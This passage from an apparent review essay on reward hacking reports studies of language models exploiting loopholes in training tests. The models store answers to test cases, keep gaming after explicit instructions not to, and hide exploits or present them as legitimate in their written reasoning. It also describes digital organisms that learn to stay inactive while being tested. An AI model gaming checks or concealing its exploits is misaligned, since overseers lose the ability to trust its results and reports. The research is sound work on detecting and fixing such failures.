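The last candidate explanation is that the missing condition is common sense to people. Nobody tells a person to leave the table where it is while sliding a block across it. Almost every catalogue entry fits this explanation, but that is expected, because cases enter the catalogue by looking absurd to human readers. Common sense may explain why designers leave conditions out, but not why language models exploit the omissions, since the models often have the common sense in question. When Hu and colleagues asked one of their trained models about the exploits, it still identified them as reward hacking, but it described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking. In Nishimura-Gasparian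 and colleagues' settings, some gaming remained even after models were given the missing condition through an explicit instruction not to use an exploit. This explanation therefore rests on anecdote, and the experiments on language models count against it as a full explanation.

### What happens after a patch

An engineer might object that all these failures are ordinary bugs that can be fixed once someone notices them, as a rear bumper fixes the robot that drives backwards. Most software improves this way, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that AI developers repeatedly patch their training tasks as new exploits appear. Krakovna answers that fifty loopholes are not obvious, even if any one of them looks obvious afterwards. This answer is about the number of loopholes and leaves open what happens after a particular patch.

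Patching sometimes works. Renaming the trains kept Helff and colleagues' model from using shortcuts throughout a 500-step run, because every such shortcut relied on the names. A filter that only banned plain lists would have missed one answer by GPT-5, which looked like a proper rule but mentioned particular cars one after another.

Adding more tests was less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues gave the agents visible tests that combined features, the difference between visible and hidden test results fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task. On the compiler task, the difference rose by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that placed conflicting demands on tightly connected code. On several other tasks, it barely changed.

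Fixing known loopholes can also leave others open. Hu and colleagues wrote a stricter test program that blocked all three known weaknesses, and used it to audit the models they had trained. Two of the four models still passed some of its tests, mainly by storing answers to particular test cases, which the stricter program did not detect. They never trained a model against the stricter program, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would learn to exploit it. They also report that forbidding the exploits in the prompt during training delayed and reduced the gaming but did not prevent it.

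In one catalogue entry, a researcher wanted to limit how fast digital organisms copied themselves. After each mutation, the system tested the organism in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stay inactive during it, so the researcher randomised the test's inputs to make it unrecognisable. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, which let some of them pass. Each patch changed the conditions of selection, but selection continued under the new conditions. This is an anecdote about evolution, not a measured rate.

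The comparison with ordinary bugs also holds only if somebody notices the failure. For two of Hu and colleagues' four models, nearly all the written reasoning that accompanied an exploit hid it or presented it as legitimate, although nobody had trained the models to conceal anything. When a second agent reviewed the code, fewer exploits got through, but some reviewers also rejected genuine solutions.

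Ganesan's system checks scoring programs for flaws before the search begins. After one agent writes a scoring program, the system runs it on examples with known results, and a second agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the program will accept. After the search, a third agent checks the best solution without seeing the scoring program. In one of the three runs with these checks, the score favored worse solutions, and Ganesan reports that none of the checks caught the error.
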